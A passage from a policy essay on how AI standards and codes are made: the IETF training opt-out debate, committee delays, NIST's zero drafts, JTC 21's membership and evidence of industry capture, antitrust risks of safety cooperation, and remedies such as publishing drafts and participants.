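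The August 2026 deadline also passed without a standard. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by early November participants had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search and were close to agreement on training, but were still arguing about inference. Alissa Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and was on the committee that planned the 2024 workshop.

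Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had already backed a separate proposal on 30 October. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, lets website owners refuse AI training by every participating company with a few lines in robots.txt. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but it uses the working group's definition of training, and many existing crawlers can already read its format. Cooper notes that all four companies have promised to support it by 2027, which could make it the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

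In Farrell and Saloner's model, where companies may commit while a committee is still talking, this would count as a success because publishers get a simple way to refuse training sooner. But the proposal leaves out search and inference, where the companies have more to lose. Cooper finds the omission of search notable, since two of the four companies handle almost all web searches. The companies also interpret the new signal differently, which is the kind of inconsistency the workshop had met to end. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* applies it to training, while Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover "grounding", in which the Gemini model bases its answers on web content.

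The wording may also matter in law. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Cooper notes that signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with the AI Act. A definition that began as a technical convenience could therefore affect which uses of a publisher's work are acceptable in Europe, which gives both sides good reason to contest it.

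### How much commercial stakes slow a committee

Simcoe measured this kind of delay at the IETF in an earlier period by following 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. The organisation began among academic and government researchers, but the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on its mailing list ending in .com or .net.

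Commercial groups might be slower because they take on harder problems, so Simcoe compared standards with the experimental proposals and background papers that working groups also publish. Those documents go through the same process as standards, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to block them. Standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last revision, compared with 595 for the unendorsed documents.

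Each percentage-point increase in commercial participation widened the gap between the time for a standard and the time for an unendorsed document by 7.8 days. A 30-point increase would widen it by nearly eight months.

The estimated effect depends on the method. It fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error, when he allowed for the chance that groups had moved their most controversial drafts to the unendorsed track. Among standards alone, each extra point was associated with 4.2 more days, or about four months over the whole rise. The eight-month figure is higher because unendorsed documents came out slightly faster in the more commercial groups, and Simcoe assumes that standards would have too if companies had nothing to fight over. The journal version, *Standard Setting Committees* (2012),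 also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

The unendorsed documents are useful evidence about exploration because they often came from the same groups as the standards. Commercial interests didn't slow down documents that would not become standards. Groups sometimes used unendorsed documents to try out ideas. For example, the IETF published a proposal for managing network congestion as an experiment, and its ideas later reappeared in a candidate standard. Simcoe did not test whether standards that began this way took less time overall.

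Delays were also about five months longer, relative to unendorsed documents, when a draft had an academic or non-profit author, although this result was weaker in comparisons within a single group. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, while a university researcher may be working on only one. An exploratory forum that brings in more academics could therefore produce a better list of issues and still leave the academics in a weak position once bargaining starts.

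Slower work can produce a better standard, and Simcoe did not measure what users gained or lost. In earlier drafts of the paper, he found that standards received more citations when they took longer. This could mean that the slower standards were better, or only that people argue more over important ones.

By Simcoe's figures, the AI preferences group is not unusually slow. In early December 2026 it had existed for just under 700 days, while his average of 774 days counts only from the first draft. The original deadline, less than eight months after the charter, was unrealistic. The workshop probably saved the group some time by keeping audits and enforcement off the agenda, but it did little to settle the question of inference, because publishers and AI companies still stood to gain from different answers. Simcoe found that committees agree faster when a technology isn't about to become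 commercial, but the workshop took place nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Writing a draft before the committee starts

In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects ideas from anyone interested and writes a nearly complete standard before a standards body takes up the subject. Dunietz calls the pilot "a pre-standardization effort explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development" in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

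NIST first asks which topics matter most. It then publishes a short paper on the direction a standard might take, writes a draft, revises it after comments, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. NIST aims to save time and to hear from people who rarely join standards committees, since commenting takes far less effort than attending meetings for years. But comments become part of the public record, so a company that wants to admit its own documentation is poor has less protection than it would under the Chatham House Rule.

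The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first zero draft, lists what developers should or could tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026, about 16 months after the pilot began, and took comments until 16 September. NIST has also published a detailed outline of the second draft, on testing and evaluation. The second draft will offer a general framework rather than concentrate on particular test methods, which may make it easier to agree on but less useful for deciding whether a model is safe.

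At the end of July, NIST had not submitted either text to a standards body, so the pilot had not shown that it saved any time. A fair estimate of the time saved would include NIST's preparation time. If a zero draft takes two years to prepare and cuts one year from the committee's work, the whole process takes longer, though the standard may still be better.

NIST also accepts that a committee will probably change its drafts. A ready-made draft should help when people mostly need someone to write the text, as they might for a dataset description template. It would have helped the AI preferences group less, because that group had plenty of drafts but could not agree on what they should say. A company that dislikes a zero draft can comment politely and save its real opposition for the committee, where an objection can delay the standard.

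### Missed dates in Europe

JTC 21 shows what can happen when a law depends on standards that don't exist yet. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in 2021, two years before the Commission's request. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but would not be ready until 2026. Smith, in *What happened*, gives several reasons for the delay, including the complexity of the work and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standards. The AI Act also contains requirements that no existing international work covered, so the committee could not simply borrow from earlier discussion elsewhere. The EU adopted the final text of the act only in 2024, so the experts drafted for some time without knowing exactly what the law would require.

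In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The new target was the fourth quarter of 2026.

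The shortcuts were controversial. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Some wanted to be ready for August 2026, when many of the act's requirements were due to apply, while others worried about technical quality and broad agreement. He writes that by then the delays had put the law's timetable in doubt.

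Small drafting groups had not resolved the AI preferences dispute, because the full group still had to agree and could reopen everything. CEN and CENELEC reduced the risk of such reopening by letting the working groups comment on the six drafts without requiring their consensus. The public enquiry remains open to all national members and interested parties. But when the formal vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC defer the enquiry comments to the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 will start preparing immediately after publication. A serious fault found during the enquiry may therefore remain in the published standard.

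Publication won't give companies legal protection immediately either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will cite each standard in the official journal only after examining whether it accurately reflects the AI Act. If the small group settled a disagreement among the experts by choosing vague wording, the Commission's reviewers may object to the same passage.

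## Who takes part, who pays, and evidence of capture

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the experts who write Europe's AI standards, so outsiders cannot tell who is finishing the delayed drafts. If most of them work for AI companies, those companies may be writing the rules for their own products. But company engineers know things about AI systems that few other people do, and a committee without them might produce a standard nobody could follow.

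### How to steer a forum that decides nothing

Later rules often start from a forum's work, so an interested party can gain a lot by setting the forum's agenda, supplying its experts and drafts, or funding it.

Control of the agenda is the hardest form of capture to detect, because every agenda leaves out most subjects. The workshop on AI crawlers left out audits, for instance, and company staff chose the questions in the trials of public input. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that somebody proposed the missing subject, an interested party opposed it, and the organisers dropped it for a reason they did not apply to other subjects.

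A party that supplies the experts or the first draft should leave more evidence of its influence. Its internal policy may reappear in the text, or people it recruited may decide a vote. In 1980 a US standards body, the National Fire Protection Association, was considering a proposal to let builders run electrical wiring through plastic tubing as well as steel. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, which rejected it by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that they had got round its rules without breaking them. In the resulting case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the largest steel tubing maker from antitrust liability. Few claims of capture in AI have evidence this good, with a known motive, known recruits and a vote so close that the recruits clearly decided it.

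A sponsor may influence people without asking them for anything. A contract that gives the sponsor a say over the text would be strong evidence of capture, as would a change made soon after the sponsor objected. Reviews of many drug trials have found that trials funded by the manufacturer favoured its product more often than trials funded by others. There are too few forums on AI to make a similar comparison.

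### What policy experts say about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies influence US rules on general-purpose AI. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, including four in Europe.

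| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and take part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
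| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers defer to prestigious people in the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which then influences policymakers | 7 |

The ranking measures how often experts mentioned each channel, not how many rules each one changes. The interviewers also showed experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so no company lobbyist had the chance to argue that apparent agenda-setting is often just answering officials' questions. Agenda-setting's first place in the ranking still matters for exploratory forums, because setting an agenda is much of what they do.

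Most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large firms seeking strict rules to keep out small ones, as an older theory holds. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest. But the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes were harmful. It is easier to judge a forum against its stated purpose, although a sponsor can write a purpose that suits its interests.

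In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news articles published around major AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, some of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The study is good evidence of what companies try in public, weaker evidence of which attempts succeed, and very weak evidence of what happens in private meetings that no journalist heard about.

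### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the members of JTC 21 for *Bias baked in* (2025). JTC 21 is the committee responsible for the AI Act's standards. Its secretariat did not answer a request for a list of members, so the Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from other online profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society groups. The other 29 fit none of these categories.

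Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the sample. Consultants seem likely to be overrepresented, because those who want clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. The Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to appear than others.

The official figures on JTC 21's membership are confusing. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200 and acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It based this on the results of a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21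 had sent to members in March 2025.

The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, 62 per cent of that sample would also have counted as outside industry. In its reply, the Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members answered, and the full results are on a platform that the public cannot use. So whether industry has a majority may depend on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose.

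A headcount also doesn't show how much work each person does. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people follow the work closely and at most five write the text. A multinational can take part in several delegations by joining the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. Another expert described hearing people from seven countries agree: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee has agreed on.

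Smaller organisations struggle to keep up. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also found unequal participation and influence in the committees, and warned that complying with the standards would cost companies a lot each year. The lead author runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of a German AI industry association, so the concern about unequal influence extends beyond campaigners. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies also seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights, a problem that adding more engineers, even from small firms, would not fix.

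The best test of capture in JTC 21 so far is a dispute over quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and was also JTC 21's editor for this work. An expert active in both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21 told the Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard. It treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company following it could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the law.

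Although the companies had supplied the starting text and an editor, they did not get the standard adopted unchanged. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but nobody has published evidence that they planned it.

There is even less evidence about sponsorship. JTC 21 met in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored a meeting in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. The Observatory does not connect either event to a change in a standard.

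### Two European texts and their drafts

Changes between drafts might show influence where membership figures can't. Two European texts on AI lost provisions that safety and rights advocates wanted, and in both cases companies had a good deal of access to the drafters.

| Subject | Earlier text | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable uses, ethics guidelines (2019) | "Red lines" in members' working text | "Critical concerns" |
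| Long-term risks, ethics guidelines | A passage naming artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI | A short paragraph, with examples in a footnote |
| Illegal discrimination, code of practice (2025) | A risk that makers of the most advanced models had to assess, in the second draft | Not one of the four risks that they must always assess |

A group of 52 experts, appointed by the Commission in 2018, wrote the ethics guidelines. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped draft a list of things that nobody should do with AI in Europe, including lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalls that the group's chair, formerly of Nokia, first asked to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive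 vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" too. He had raised the issue before the guidelines were published. In his slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, *AI at the service of society*, he complained that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines.

Ursula Pachl, another member, who represented consumer organisations, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment, led Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. The final guidelines kept a paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term risks, though a footnote adds that many people find the examples unrealistic. AlgorithmWatch therefore slightly overstates the change when it reports that a section on these risks disappeared completely.

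These accounts are consistent with pressure from industry, but also with other explanations. Metzinger says that some members from outside industry also wanted a more positive text, and a group of 52 people looking for consensus will often settle on softer words. A ban may also have seemed out of place in voluntary guidelines. In June 2019 the same group published separate policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act banned social scoring five years later, so if companies wanted to keep that idea out of European law, removing two words from the guidelines didn't achieve it.

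The later ban also does not show that the group had much influence on policy. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, ethics experts from the group complained that the Commission's 2020 White Paper had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

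The code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight because developers can use it to comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms. Independent experts led four working groups, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

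Companies that make these models also attended separate workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected to this in *Coded for Privileged Access*. In June 2025 they complained to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had again given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process was ending.

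The drafters had a practical reason to meet the companies separately. If a code requires developers to test their models, the tests must be possible to run, and only the developers know much about their own systems. But the drafters could have gotten this information in meetings that had a published record or included a few outside experts.

The most disputed change came in the third draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies must assess to an optional list. Lobbying could explain this, but so could the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, since much simpler software can also discriminate. The US government also sent the Commission a letter pressing it to change the code, but Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported the letter at the end of April, about seven weeks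 after the third draft came out. The letter may have affected the final text but can't explain the change on discrimination.

The final code still requires makers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights more generally and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. Meta's refusal to sign the code counts against the claim that companies simply got what they wanted, although a company that prefers no rules might reject even a weak code. Notes from the private workshops would be the most useful evidence, because readers could compare the companies' requests with the next draft.

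### When competitors talk to each other

Companies can also face legal trouble for talking to each other rather than to officials. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development to improve safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked governments to support a global slowdown.

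The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can infer an agreement without a signed contract, but not from similar behaviour alone. So the case may depend on whether the essay and the replies were opinions about policy or promises between competitors.

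A developer might say in an exploratory forum that it would slow down if its rivals did. That may give the rivals the assurance they need, but a plaintiff's lawyer could present the same remark as an offer to collude.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected the public from dangerous buildings. An agreement to use a common safety test would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models, because the companies could still compete on price, quality and speed. The legal risk therefore comes mainly from discussing pace and release dates.

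Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

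In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for such guidance by stating that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement could cover information about failed safety tests and ways for models to escape their controls, while excluding prices and launch dates. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. But guidance of this kind doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. An exemption would protect companies better from such suits, but would also make real collusion harder to punish.

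Antitrust risk also makes private meetings less attractive. If someone later sues over a meeting with no minutes, the companies will have little evidence that they discussed only safety. Having a lawyer sit in and keep a record reduces that danger, but it probably also makes participants less candid.

### Remedies and what they cost in candor

The EU already funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses, and total about €4.2 million. This money has to cover every standard they follow, not only those on AI.

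With this funding, the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, the consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead the task group that sent out the questionnaire. The environmental organisation mostly just follows the work. None of the four can vote, and nobody has compared texts written with and without them, so it is hard to tell how much influence they have had. Funding seems to make them only slightly less candid, although an organisation that depends on a grant may be slower to criticise its funder. Private funding raises the same problem. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* notes that Access Now, one of the few civil society groups among the 52 experts, also received funding from technology companies.

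Publishing drafts lets readers notice a change and ask who wanted it, as critics did when discrimination was dropped from the code's mandatory list. This works less well if publication starts late. The first public draft of the ethics guidelines, in December 2018, already used the heading "critical concerns", so comparing it with the final text would not have revealed the red lines. It would be better to publish the document that drafters start from, then explain each major change without naming who proposed it. Publishing a transcript would reduce candor more, judging by the Fed's experience.

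Disclosure of interests has more mixed support, although in theory a listener who knows a speaker's bias can correct for it. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A committee therefore shouldn't assume that a declaration of interests at the start of a meeting has dealt with bias.

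Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. The Commission refused, saying that experts would then have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to publishing who employs each expert or which clients a consultant represents. The expert-group rules have not always made interests public either. For example, the Commission refused to release the ethics group's declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

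The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and finds that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

CEN and CENELEC could answer much of this criticism by publishing a list of participants, without recording anyone's remarks. Their code of conduct currently forbids participants from revealing who else took part when they use information from a meeting. The crawler workshop named its participants, and people there still spoke frankly. Some consultants might stay away if their clients wanted to remain hidden. The committee would lose their expertise, but the remaining members would have a better idea of whose interests the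 others represented.
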